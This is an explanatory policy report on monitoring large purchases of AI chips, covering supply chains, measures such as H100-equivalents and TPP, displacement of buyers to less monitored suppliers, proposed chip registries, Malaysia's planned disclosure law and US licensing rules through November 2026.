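# Monitoring large purchases of AI chips, and whether buyers move to less monitored suppliers

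## How AI chips are sold, and what it means to monitor a purchase

The most capable AI systems run on specialised chips. Few companies design these chips, and one company manufactures nearly all of them. Governments and researchers have therefore proposed monitoring who buys them in large quantities. Sellers would keep records of large orders, report them to a government, or wait for permission before delivering them. The United States has gone furthest with one group of buyers, restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. A common objection to all these schemes is that buyers will go elsewhere. They may split one order into several, buy smuggled chips, rent computing power abroad, or turn to a manufacturer whose sales nobody monitors. To find out how often they do so, and under which kinds of control, we first need to know how the chips reach their users and how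 a move could be measured.

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. Examples include Nvidia's H100 (released in 2022) and B300 (2025), Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. The work consists of vast numbers of multiplications and additions that can run at the same time, so developers divide it among thousands of linked chips. A frontier project needs tens to hundreds of thousands of chips, according to *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview by the research institute Epoch AI. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) estimates that the hardware of the leading system in March 2025, xAI's Colossus data centre, cost about $7 billion and that the system needed about 300 megawatts of power. If the trends in that paper hold, the leading system in June 2030 will need 2 million chips and cost $200 billion.

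Purchases on this scale are hard to hide, which is much of the case for governing AI through its hardware. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argued that computing power is easier to govern than data, algorithms or trained models, because people can copy those freely. Chips are physical, so a seller can withhold them and an inspector can count them. Large clusters are also conspicuous, and the chip supply chain runs through a handful of firms. Sastry, Heim and colleagues also noted that some dangerous models may need little computing power, and that controls give people a reason to evade them.

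### From the designer to the renter

The designer of an AI chip gives the factory, or foundry, files that set out the chip's physical layout, according to IAPS's *How AI Chips Are Made*. Nvidia designs the H100, for example, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures it. TSMC makes nearly all leading AI chips, including those of Google, Amazon and AMD. Three firms (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) supply most of the fast memory, which TSMC joins to the processor. TSMC therefore knows how many chips of each design it has made and for which designer, but it has no particular reason to know who will use them.

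Most Nvidia chips are used in servers, and Nvidia assembles only a minority of those servers itself. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how the institute counts chips, cites a 2023 estimate that Nvidia's own H100 servers brought in about 20% of its data-centre revenue. Companies such as Dell and Supermicro assembled or sold the other servers. Nvidia's invoice therefore often names a server maker, and Nvidia learns who the final customer is only if that customer deals with it directly or somebody passes the name on.

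The server maker knows who ordered the machines and where it sent them. If the customer is a reseller, the server maker may not know where the machines go next, and the reseller may not know where they go after its own delivery. Each resale adds a point at which a record can be wrong or stop. Resale is the natural place for diversion, the delivery of legally sold chips to a user or country not allowed to have them.

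The operator of a data centre knows which machines it houses and who pays to use them, and the renter knows what the computation is for. The original seller may know none of this, and in AI the renter is often the party a regulator would care about most. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, as Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) notes. They rent from Microsoft, Amazon, Google and others. By May 2026 Anthropic had also agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, the first of xAI's two big data centres in Memphis, which has the equivalent of some 300,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The deal gave a competing developer control over how one of the world's larger clusters is used, but no chips were sold, so even a complete record of purchases would still show xAI as the buyer.

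Google does the high-level design of its own AI chip, the TPU. The chip company Broadcom then completes the design, orders production from TSMC and sells the finished chips to Google. For most of the TPU's history there was no outside buyer, though Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* predicted direct sales to customers such as Anthropic in 2026. Anyone logging chip purchases has to decide whether to count Broadcom's deliveries to Google. This choice matters because Google's TPUs made up about a fifth of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

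### How many chips there are, and who owns them

Epoch AI estimates that the five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips by late 2025. By coincidence, this is also about 20 million H100-equivalents, a unit that weights each chip by its computing power. Some of these chips were still waiting to be installed, so Epoch AI put the working stock at 12 to 16 million H100-equivalents, depending on how long the wait is.

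Ownership of AI chips is very concentrated. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held over 70% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone had about a quarter of the world total, or some 5 million H100-equivalents. Chinese companies held just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips or computing power they rented abroad.

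A regulator could follow most of the world's AI chips by dealing with five well-known companies, none of which could easily conceal an order. But the remainder is large in absolute terms. A buyer with just one per cent of the world's stock would have 200,000 H100-equivalents, as many as Colossus 1 contained in February 2025, when it was first in Epoch AI's record of the largest AI data centres.

Outsiders also cannot find such a buyer by subtracting known purchases from total sales, because the companies mostly do not publish exact sales. Epoch AI estimates sales from revenue and prices, and most of its 90% intervals span a factor of about two. Its best estimates are for Nvidia, but its model gave 2.54 million Blackwell-generation chips shipped by October 2025, while Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had announced 3 million. The difference of 460,000 chips would be enough to equip several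 frontier projects. It probably comes from how the estimate was made rather than from hidden chips, but confirming this would require information that is not public, such as sellers' records.

The stock of AI chips also grows so fast that any total is soon out of date. The computing capacity added each quarter has risen about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. By Epoch AI's count, Broadcom alone shipped TPUs equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, a tenth of all the AI computing capacity sold worldwide up to the end of 2025.

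### Two ways to measure an order

A threshold written as a number of chips would treat chips with very different computing power as equal. In Epoch AI's production data, one A100, Nvidia's leading chip before the H100, counts as about 0.32 of an H100. An H20, a weakened version that Nvidia made for the Chinese market, counts as 0.15. The total also depends on what counts as a chip. Huang's figure for Blackwell was in fact 6 million because he counted the two pieces of silicon inside each package separately.

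H100-equivalents solve this by comparing speeds. The number of H100-equivalents is the chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second, divided by the same figure for the H100 and multiplied by the number of chips. In an 8-bit operation, each number takes up eight binary digits. Shorter numbers are less exact but faster to process. Epoch AI uses "dense" speeds, which exclude the speed gained by skipping zeros.

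US export rules, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces, measure chips by total processing performance (TPP). TPP is a chip's peak dense speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of those operations. If a chip supports several bit lengths, BIS's October 2023 definition uses the one that gives the highest TPP. Aggregate TPP is the total for all the chips in a group.

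Here are two orders of 1,000 chips each, on Nvidia's rated speeds.

| Order | Peak dense speed per chip (trillion operations a second) | H100-equivalents | TPP per chip | Aggregate TPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 H100s | about 1,980 at 8 bits | 1,000 | about 15,800 | about 15.8 million |
| 1,000 B300s | about 4,500 at 8 bits; about 13,500 at 4 bits | about 2,300 | about 54,000 | about 54 million |

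The TPP values are calculated from the maker's ratings and are not official classifications, and the B300's value is approximate. Nvidia rates the B300 about 10% higher when it comes in a GB300 rack, its usual form. Using that rating would raise the order to about 2,500 H100-equivalents and 60 million TPP.

The order of B300s is 3.4 times as large as the order of H100s when measured in TPP, but 2.3 times as large in H100-equivalents. The two measures usually agree more closely because halving the bit length tends to double a chip's speed, which leaves the product of the two unchanged. For this reason, Epoch AI says that the choice of measure rarely matters. The B300 is an exception because its speed triples from 8 bits to 4. A purchase threshold (a quantity above which a buyer must report or get permission) would therefore apply to smaller orders of B300s if it were written in TPP than if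 it were written in H100-equivalents. Both measures are theoretical ratings, and how much useful work a cluster does also depends on memory and the links between chips.

### Four strengths of control, and four ways to move

The mildest form of monitoring is a log in which the seller records who bought chips, how many, and where they went. A government sees this log only if it asks to. A seller can only keep a useful log if it knows its customer, so proposals often add a know-your-customer check, which requires the seller to establish who the buyer is and who owns or controls it. Under a reporting requirement, the seller must send this information to a government, which can combine reports from many sellers into a chip registry, a record of who holds which chips that is updated when they change hands. A cap or licence goes further, because sales above some threshold need permission. A ban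 prohibits sales of any size, usually to named countries or customers.

A buyer's incentive to move to a less monitored supplier should grow with the strictness of the control. A log means a little paperwork for an ordinary buyer. A report may also expose the buyer's commercial plans, a licence brings delay and possible refusal, and a ban leaves no lawful way to get the chips. If this is right, we can infer little about how buyers would respond to a log from evidence that a ban led to smuggling.

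The ordering holds for buyers with nothing to hide, but someone buying for a barred customer may fear having to log the purchase accurately almost as much as a ban, since the entry would reveal the customer. A light control could therefore drive away the few buyers it was most meant to detect, while nearly all the others stay with their suppliers. Whether it does depends on how carefully anyone checks the entries.

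Buyers who do move have four main options, and each spoils the record differently.

- **Splitting the order.** The term for this in banking is structuring: one large transaction becomes several small ones, each below the threshold. The chips come from the same sellers as before, and what the regulator loses is the sight of a single large buyer. Where a control has no threshold, there is nothing to gain by it.
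- **Diverted chips.** The original sale may appear in the log, correctly, under a name that is no longer the user's.
- **Renting elsewhere.** Remote access is the use of chips in someone else's data centre. The chips may be fully on record, with their owner's name against them and nobody's name against the work.
- **Another maker's chips.** The purchase never enters the monitored channel. The main maker outside the usual chain is China's Huawei, whose chips accounted for roughly 6% of the total in 2025.

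Leading developers have said publicly that they want more chips than they can get, and Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the hourly price of rented AI chips had risen by about 30% that year. A buyer who leaves a supplier in this market may not find another with chips to sell. But scarcity also raises the price of diverted chips.

### The displacement rate

Displacement is a move of activity from a controlled channel to another because of the control. The displacement rate puts a number on it:

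displacement rate = rise in the uncontrolled channel caused by the control ÷ fall in the controlled channel caused by the control

Suppose a new reporting duty cuts monitored purchases by 100 chips and raises unmonitored purchases by 30. Displacement is 30%, and total purchases fall by 70. At 100% displacement, the duty only shifts purchases from monitored to unmonitored, and above 100% it increases the total.

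Whether a result is good depends on the control's purpose. If the aim is to keep chips from certain buyers, the net fall of 70 is a success and the other 30 are leakage. If the aim is only to know where chips are, the 30 are still a loss, but the 70 are not a success, because the control wasn't meant to deter those buyers. The displacement rate should also be reported with the size of the fall. If a log reduces sales by two chips out of a million, and both are bought elsewhere, the displacement rate is 100% but the log has done almost no harm.

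The amount of displacement also depends on whether one counts chips or computing power. In Epoch AI's data, Huawei's Ascend 910B has about 35% of an H100's computing power. If a control led buyers to replace 100 H100s with 100 Ascend 910Bs, displacement would be 100% in chips and about 35% in computing power.

The phrase "caused by the control" is the hard part of the formula because it requires an estimate of what would have happened without the control. In a market that grows 2.5-fold a year, a plain count before and after will mislead. If monitored purchases in the invented example stood at 1,000 chips a quarter before the duty began, and unmonitored ones at 100, growth alone would have brought them to 2,500 and 250 a year later. If the actual figures are then 2,400 and 280, the duty cut monitored purchases by 100 chips a quarter and pushed 30 of those to unmonitored channels. Someone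 comparing only the two dates would see that both channels had grown and conclude that the duty had no effect on monitored purchases.

Estimates of displacement depend heavily on what sales would have been without the restriction. In October 2023 the United States barred exports to China of the A800 and H800, two Nvidia chips designed to comply with its earlier rules. In Epoch AI's data, combined sales of the two chips fell by about 43,000 H100-equivalents between the third and fourth quarters of that year. Over the same period, sales of the H100 and H200, which Nvidia could not legally sell to China, rose by about 163,000. Dividing the rise by the fall gives a displacement rate of about 380%, which is implausible because H100 sales were already growing quickly and had risen by 109,000 the quarter before. If they would have risen by another 109,000 anyway, the rate drops to about 125%. If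 they would have grown by the same percentage as in the previous quarter, sales fell short of the trend and the rate is negative. The quarterly figures are also modelled, and they don't show whether any H100s went to Chinese buyers.

The usual remedy is a comparison group of similar buyers, countries or products that the control did not affect. This works poorly for AI chips because five companies own most of them, leaving few similar buyers to compare, and nearly all buyers draw on the same limited supply. When a control stops one sale, the chips can go to the next customer in the queue. Sales outside the controlled channel then rise even if none of the original buyers has moved. Distinguishing this from displacement requires knowing who the buyers were, because sales outside the channel rise in both cases.

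## The case for recording who buys AI chips

Finding out whether buyers have moved to less monitored suppliers requires knowing who the buyers were. No government is publicly known to have a full list. A chip registry would create one without giving the government power to refuse a sale.

The case for recording who buys AI chips is that governments will need the record for almost anything else they might do about the chips. Sastry and colleagues give the example of a law that requires safety measures in the training of frontier AI systems. A court can punish a developer for breaking that law only if somebody notices, and officials are unlikely to notice if they don't know which companies have enough chips to train such a system. Export rules are hard to enforce for the same reason, because a customs service cannot tell that 500 chips have left the country illegally if it never knew they had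 arrived.

Records would also matter if governments agreed to limit AI development, since neither side would simply take the other's word. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) consider how countries such as the United States and China might check on each other, and the first task they discuss is finding the chips. An inspector who can account for nearly all of a country's AI chips and confirm what they are doing has good grounds to rule out a large secret project. Seeing one data centre reveals very little if the inspector doesn't know how many others exist. Governments without this information have to guess. Sastry and colleagues recall the Cold War "missile gap", when mistaken estimates of Soviet missile numbers created political pressure in the United States to build more missiles.

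A record of chip owners would also help in an emergency. If an AI system is causing serious harm, a government may want the data centre that runs it to shut it down within hours. Officials could use the record to find out which companies to call, although it would not identify the system's operator, who may be renting the chips. Compiling a list of chip owners after the emergency has begun would be much harder.

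A partial record would help with all of this, provided officials know roughly how much is missing. If they wrongly believe it is complete, they may rule out a secret project that exists, so a good registry needs ways to detect errors.

### From the factory to the scrapyard

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed a directory of chip owners, with records starting at the factory. The directory could catch mistakes and lies. For example, suppose a factory makes 10,000 AI chips.

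The maker registers each chip under an identifier that is hard to copy or remove. Inspectors compare the number of registered chips with the factory's output. If the factory finished 10,000 working chips and the registry has 9,800, then 200 are missing before any have been sold. This check is feasible because few factories can make advanced chips. Shavit put the number at fewer than two dozen worldwide in 2023. A larger number of other plants then cut up the silicon wafers and package the chips, so Shavit would track custody at every handover. If chips disappear on the way, the last recorded holder must account for them.

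At the first sale, the maker enters the buyer's name in the registry. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes that inspectors compare the registry with customs documents, shipping documents and buyers' own purchase records. If the maker reports 10,000 chips sold and the buyer reports 9,500 received, either one of them is wrong or 500 chips are missing. This comparison would not expose a front company that reports its purchases accurately; only a know-your-customer check might.

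Resale is harder to track because a registry has to rely on the parties to report it. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies, wanted large owners to report their sales as well as their purchases. Its *Request for Comment on BIS Rule for Establishment of Reporting Requirements* (October 2024) warned that the biggest AI companies would probably sell their older chips as Nvidia's next generation arrived, leaving a large gap in the reporting. Owners have a reason to report sales. If one sells 1,000 chips without reporting it, the registry will still list it as the owner, but it won't have the chips to show an inspector.

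When a data centre installs the chips, its operator reports their number and type. Chips that have a recorded buyer but that no operator has reported may be in a warehouse, in transit or in another country. A delay of some months is normal, so a single late entry proves little, but a buyer whose chips never seem to get installed warrants a visit.

Inspectors can detect missing chips by checking a random sample. If 1% of the registered chips are missing, a random check of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95). If 5% are missing, 59 checks give the same chance. A sample of 300 works about as well for a million registered chips as for 10,000, if inspectors can reach all of them. But sampling from the registry can't detect chips that nobody registered. Finding those takes a full count of a building or a discrepancy at the factory. The identifiers also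 have to be genuine, and Scher and Thiergart warn that ordinary serial numbers would not withstand a determined government.

Eventually the owner reports the chip as scrapped. A false report would remove a working chip from the records, so inspectors would want to see the remains. Shavit suggests investigating whenever many of one owner's chips are lost or destroyed beyond recognition.

Nobody has yet run such a system for AI chips. Scher and Thiergart rate the feasibility of an ownership and location registry as high and think governments could set one up in under a year. But they assume political will on the scale of the US response to the 11 September 2001 attacks, and they have low confidence in most of their estimates.

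### What the United States tried

The closest the United States has come to a registry was a reporting requirement in Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. Companies that acquired, developed or possessed a "potential large-scale computing cluster" had to tell the federal government where it was and how much computing power it had, but chip sellers did not have to report their sales.

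It also applied only to very large clusters. The order defined these as machines in a single data centre, joined by a network faster than 100 gigabits a second, with a theoretical maximum of at least 10²⁰ operations a second for training AI. That is about 50,000 H100s at their 8-bit speed, or about 100,000 at 16 bits, where they are half as fast. The definition did not specify a bit length, so one could also argue that about 7,400 B300s were enough, at their 4-bit speed.

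The Future of Life Institute thought the threshold might be too high. The order also required developers to report any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and a cluster at the threshold could in theory train such a model in under 12 days. A cluster a tenth of that size would need about four months, and its owner would not have had to report the cluster. The institute suggested that 10¹⁹ operations a second might be better.

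In September 2024 BIS proposed a rule to make the reporting regular. Companies would report every quarter on the large training runs and clusters they had that quarter or planned for the next six months. In its comment on the proposal, the Future of Life Institute also asked for a registry of the individual chips in large American clusters, reports from chip makers on large purchases, and reports from data centres on the number and type of chips they house. BIS could then compare the reports from chip makers, data centres and developers. If a company left a cluster out of its own report, BIS could still find it in the supplier's report, unless the supplier had left it out too.

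None of this came into force. BIS had not issued a final rule when President Trump revoked the executive order on 20 January 2025. The revocation ended the cluster reporting duty and left BIS's proposal without the order it was meant to carry out.

There appears to be no published evidence that any company moved its chips, or bought from a different supplier, because of the reporting duty. This is only weak evidence that reporting is harmless. The duty lasted less than 15 months and the government did not publish the reports, so outsiders cannot compare companies that reported with those that did not. The few buyers large enough to be covered would also have struggled to find 50,000 chips elsewhere. The five largest American owners' share of the world's AI computing power rose between early 2024 and the end of 2025. This suggests that there was no large move away from the United States to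 avoid reporting, but the share may well have risen for other reasons.

Convergence Analysis, an AI policy research group, examined the idea of a new American chip registry before the 2024 presidential election. It found that Nvidia and AMD had over 95% of the market for high-end AI chips, so BIS could register most new chips by working with two or three firms. That figure excludes chips that companies design for their own data centres, such as Google's TPUs, so a registry based only on Nvidia's and AMD's sales would miss a large number of chips.

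The United States would find resales abroad much harder to track. According to Convergence Analysis, it has no precedent for making two foreign companies report a sale between them. It could try to do so by expanding its foreign direct product rule, which applies US export law to some goods made abroad with American technology. A company that refused to report might then lose access to American suppliers. Convergence Analysis expected substantial resistance from allies to this much American surveillance.

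### Malaysia's missing list

Malaysia is trying to enforce rules on AI chips without knowing who has them. Under the Strategic Trade Act 2010, its trade ministry requires a permit to export high-performance AI chips of US origin or to move them through Malaysia to another country. The ministry announced the requirement in July 2025. The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026) dates it to July 2026, but this seems to be an error, since other press coverage from November 2026 places the rule in the previous year.

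The permit covers chips leaving Malaysia. If a company imports chips for use in the country, the permit system creates no record of them, and someone who later smuggles them abroad will not apply for a permit. In November 2026 the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, acknowledged that some companies had rented space in Malaysian data centres, imported chips legally and then shipped them abroad.

On 12 November he announced a disclosure law to fill the gap. According to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption*, data centre operators would have to disclose how many AI chips they import, how much electricity they use, where their facilities are and who their largest customers are. The government previously concentrated on approving new projects, but now plans to monitor data centres throughout their working lives. It had approved 117 projects by the time of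 the announcement, and 55 of them were operating.

The Digital Ministry is still drafting the law, a data centre bill that it expects to bring to Parliament in 2027, but the information is needed sooner. On 19 November a US rule took effect that gives data centres until about mid-February 2027 to obtain a licence if they provide large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China. When The Star, a Malaysian newspaper, asked about these customers, Johari replied that his ministry did not yet have their details from the operators. Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, found this understandable because nobody had required operators to disclose their customers before, and most had promised those customers confidentiality. Some operators provide only the building and the power, and may have little idea who ultimately uses the machines.

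On 1 December Johari told Parliament, "We do not even know who is importing these chips," according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*. He had asked the United States for a list of the companies importing Nvidia's chips so that Malaysian officials could record them and check whether the equipment later left the country.

Even Nvidia may not have a complete list, since some of the importers may have bought from server makers or resellers. A full list would probably require records from several companies.

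Malaysia's experience supports the claim that governments can't enforce chip rules without knowing who has the chips. An export permit was of limited use to officials who had no record of imports. It's too early to say whether the disclosure law will fix this, or whether it will drive data centres to other countries.

The planned law would also make displacement hard to measure. Johari said that operators will have to declare only chips covered by US export controls. If a data centre bought Huawei chips instead of Nvidia chips, the records would show only the fall in Nvidia chips. Officials could not tell from them whether the operator had switched suppliers or bought fewer chips.

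### Why electricity use is a poor guide

A government might try to estimate the number of chips in a data centre from its existing electricity meters. Scher and Thiergart put the power needs of 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts, so the simplest estimate for a data centre drawing 13 megawatts is 10,000 H100s.

That estimate could easily be wrong by thousands of chips. Nvidia rates the H100 at 700 watts, but according to Tom's Hardware, chips do not necessarily draw their rated power in use. If the chips average 70% of their rated power, the same reading fits about 14,000 H100s. The reading also includes cooling. If the site uses half a watt on cooling and other overheads for every watt of computing, and the chips run at their rated power, there are only about 6,700.

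The chips might also not be H100s. Nvidia's newer B200 is rated at 1,000 watts. If the rest of the server's power use rises in proportion, 13 megawatts would run about 7,000 B200s, which have roughly 60% more computing power than 10,000 H100s. Many data centres also mix older and newer chips with ordinary computers not used for AI.

Given this uncertainty, it would be very hard to spot that 1,000 chips out of 10,000 had disappeared. Their absence would lower the full-load reading by 10%, and a quiet month could do the same. Electricity data are better at catching gross discrepancies. If an operator claims to be running 10,000 H100s but its data centre draws one megawatt month after month, it would need to explain the difference. Even then, some of the chips may be waiting for installation, so someone has to count them on site.

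Monitoring electricity use is no better for finding undeclared data centres. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 5,000 H100s need about six megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes. They cite an estimate that some 500 data centres worldwide have a capacity above 10 megawatts, and most data centre power is not used for AI. They also expect developers to get better at training one system across many sites, so that 20 clusters of 5,000 chips could do the work of one cluster of 100,000. For these reasons, they recommend tracking chips from the factory over searching for data centres.

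### Privacy, secrets, staff and old chips

Recording who buys AI chips raises a much smaller privacy problem than monitoring what the chips compute, although Sastry and colleagues worry about how a corrupt or oppressive government might use the record. An entry with a company's name, a number of chips and an address reveals nothing about the computations. Shavit notes that data centre operators buy most of these chips, and thinks a registry could leave out individual buyers as long as they account for only a small share. Governments also already collect comparable information. American businesses, for example, must report any cash payment above $10,000 to the tax authorities.

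Trade secrets are a more serious difficulty. Anyone who knows how many chips a company has, and when the next batch arrives, can infer a good deal about its plans. Cloud companies often keep the location and capacity of their large data centres confidential, partly for security. Sastry and colleagues warn that a regulator with this kind of information about every leading developer would be an exceptionally attractive target for spies, and that officials who later joined a competitor would take valuable knowledge with them. Tan advised Malaysia to set up a secure, confidential reporting system first. The Straits Times describes the record Malaysia has in mind as a "public registry", which would be hard to reconcile with that advice if it contained buyers' names and quantities. Even a law-abiding company might well prefer a supplier that keeps its customer list private.

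Buyers may also worry that a registry will lead to restrictions. Convergence Analysis argues that registration alone would do little harm to innovation because it restricts nothing, but adds that a registry would lay the groundwork for limits on how much computing power some organisations may have. Al Ramiah and colleagues want a registry as part of a "Compute Pause Button" that could stop large training runs altogether. If buyers expect a registry to lead to a cap, some of them may act as if the cap were already in place. Legal limits on how the records may be used could reduce this risk, although a later government could repeal them.

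BIS would also need staff to run the registry. Convergence Analysis described the agency as severely underfunded and noted that a president can order it to create a registry but typically can't give it more money without Congress. Receiving reports from a few large sellers should be affordable, but investigating discrepancies would be expensive, especially abroad. Random sampling would keep the number of checks small, but it wouldn't give inspectors access to data centres in other countries. If BIS could afford only to file the reports, most false entries would go unnoticed, while honest companies would still have to do the paperwork.

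The last objection is that millions of chips are already in use. In 2023, when hundreds of thousands had been sold, Shavit wrote that governments might be unable to find many of them. Scher and Thiergart think new laws and the small number of chipmakers could help governments locate a significant fraction of the existing chips. The rest would matter less as more chips were sold. If the total computing power ever sold keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, chips sold before a registry opens would make up 40% of it after one year, 16% after two and about 6% after three.

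However, old chips also become more useful, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable systems with less computing power. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate of a threefold improvement each year, so a system that took 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 would have taken about 1,000 in 2024. Unregistered chips would matter less each year to a government that wants to follow the leading developers, but more to one trying to keep a particular dangerous capability out of everyone's hands, because producing that capability would take fewer chips each year.

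## The case for requiring permission above a threshold

With a registry, a government can learn that a company has bought 50,000 AI chips, but by then the company has them. Officials who think the purchase is dangerous can ask questions, or go to court if some other law applies. With a licence requirement, the seller or buyer has to apply first, and the chips can't be delivered until officials approve.

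Those who favour requiring permission often want the rule to apply only above a certain quantity, because small purchases can't do the harm they worry about. A university that buys eight chips will not train a frontier system on them, and reviewing its application would leave officials less time for the company buying 50,000. Ownership is so concentrated that even a high threshold would cover most of the world's AI chips. A licence also lets a government approve a large order on the condition that the buyer secures the data centre properly or doesn't rent to certain customers, which neither a log of purchases nor a ban allows.

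Requiring permission also puts the burden of missing information on the buyer. A vague registry entry does the buyer no harm until somebody checks it, whereas an applicant who can't explain who will use the chips doesn't get them. This helps an agency that is short of staff, as BIS is. But it also delays honest buyers, whose projects could be held up for months if the agency is slow to read their applications.

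How much a permission requirement achieves depends on how high the threshold is and what it measures. The United States has drafted four versions of such a rule since January 2025, and each measures something different.

| Design | Threshold | What counts towards it | Who needs permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | 26.9 million TPP (about 1,700 H100s) | Chips shipped to one customer in a calendar year | Customers in most countries outside a group of close allies |
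| Same rule, country cap | 790 million TPP (about 50,000 H100s) | Licensed chips shipped to one country from 2025 to 2027 | The same countries |
| Draft of early 2026 | 1,000 and 200,000 GB300 chips | Chips | Foreign buyers |
| January 2026 rule | 50% of US volume | Shipments to China and Macau, compared with those to US customers | Buyers in China and Macau |
| November 2026 rule | 12 million TPP (about 750 H100s) | Computing power that a data centre provides to companies from China and other embargoed countries | Suppliers and operators of data centres outside the United States |

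### Two designs that never took effect

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the AI Diffusion Rule in the last days of the Biden administration. The rule required a licence to export advanced AI chips almost anywhere, with exceptions that BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* presented as a way to ease exports to destinations that raise no security concerns. For ordinary customers outside the closest allies, the important one was the low-volume exception, which let each customer receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) describes the conditions, which included a certification and, from 3.2 million TPP (about 200 H100s), advance notice to BIS.

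A customer who wanted more than the annual allowance had to apply, and BIS would count the order against the allocation, which limited the total for the customer's country. Orders within the allowance did not count against the allocation. Because the allowance renewed each year, a customer could build up a large stock without ever applying, reaching about 5,100 H100s over three full years.

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but that month BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. The announcement followed protests from industry and American allies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A copy of the regulations that CustomsMobile last checked in August 2026 still contained instructions for applicants on adding up their TPP for countries with an allocation. It is unknown how buyers would have responded to the caps,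 because no buyer was ever subject to one.

The draft rule of early 2026, which the government withdrew in March, set its thresholds at 1,000 and 200,000 GB300 chips. That is 54 million and 10.8 billion TPP, counting each GB300 as one B300. But Nvidia also uses the name GB300 for a module that joins two B300s to an ordinary processor, and under that definition both figures double. A rule that sets thresholds in chips has to define what counts as one chip before anyone can apply it.

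### A share of American sales

In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) relaxed its policy on direct sales to China. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case review for some chips that BIS had previously presumed it would refuse. To qualify, a chip must have a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. BIS gives Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples of chips that qualify. The MI325X has a TPP of 20,919, less than half a per cent below the limit. Nvidia's B200 has a TPP of 36,000, so it does not qualify.

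Shipments to China and Macau may not exceed half the volume that goes to American customers. If those customers bought 200,000 H200s, exporters could send up to 100,000 to China, subject to licences. Those chips would total about 1.6 billion TPP, more than 130 times the threshold that BIS set in November for computing power rented to Chinese companies abroad. The two rules don't contradict each other, because BIS would review both kinds of application case by case, but they don't seem to reflect a single judgement about what quantity is dangerous.

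The 50% limit seems intended instead to protect American buyers' place in the queue. It isn't based on what a Chinese buyer could do with the chips. Nobody has to revise the limit as the market grows, but a buyer can't know in advance how many chips it will allow, because that depends on what American customers order.

### The rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released its newest rule on 15 November 2026 and published it four days later, when it took effect. It is an interim final rule, so it binds companies while BIS is still collecting comments. Law firms give the comment deadline as either 18 or 19 January 2027, apparently because the sixtieth day is a federal holiday. According to BIS's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed BIS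 to issue it. In *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), WilmerHale takes this as a sign that the agencies disagreed about whether to issue the rule.

Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the most advanced chips, but it appeared that they could rent them in other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) responds to this gap in the Bureau's earlier controls. It requires a licence to supply advanced AI chips to a foreign data centre if the supplier knows that the data centre provides, or will provide, a large amount of computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists 24 such countries, including China, Russia and Iran.

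A large amount means more than 12 million aggregate total processing performance (TPP). BIS did not give an equivalent number of chips, but National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) calculates that 758 H100s or 223 B300s would exceed the threshold. Scher and Thiergart assume roughly 1.3 kilowatts per H100, so 758 of them would need about one megawatt. In May 2025, BIS had advised exporters to look closely at data centres above ten megawatts.

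The size of the order doesn't matter. If a data centre in Germany already rents 800 H100s to Chinese companies, its supplier seems to need a licence for even one more server. There is no yearly allowance, so the total never resets.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) classifies a customer by its ultimate parent company, so a Singaporean subsidiary of a Beijing company counts as Chinese. For direct purchases, *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) dates the licence requirement for such subsidiaries to November 2023. BIS now applies the test to rented computing power too. It also counts customers from other countries who train models for a Chinese company, take part in such training or provide the company with models. Read literally, this could include a European developer that trains its models in a European data centre and has one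 large client in Shanghai.

When data centres share resources and balance workloads as a single whole, BIS adds up their computing power, even if only software connects them. There is therefore less to gain from spreading one customer's work over several buildings.

A supplier needs a licence only if it has "knowledge" of a prohibited use, which under US export rules includes being aware that one is highly probable. BIS expects the supplier to obtain the data centre's checks on its own customers, including any direct or indirect Chinese ownership or control, and to produce them on request. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use, unless the supplier resolves the doubt first. Malaysian operators that promised their customers confidentiality may therefore have to break that promise to get more chips.

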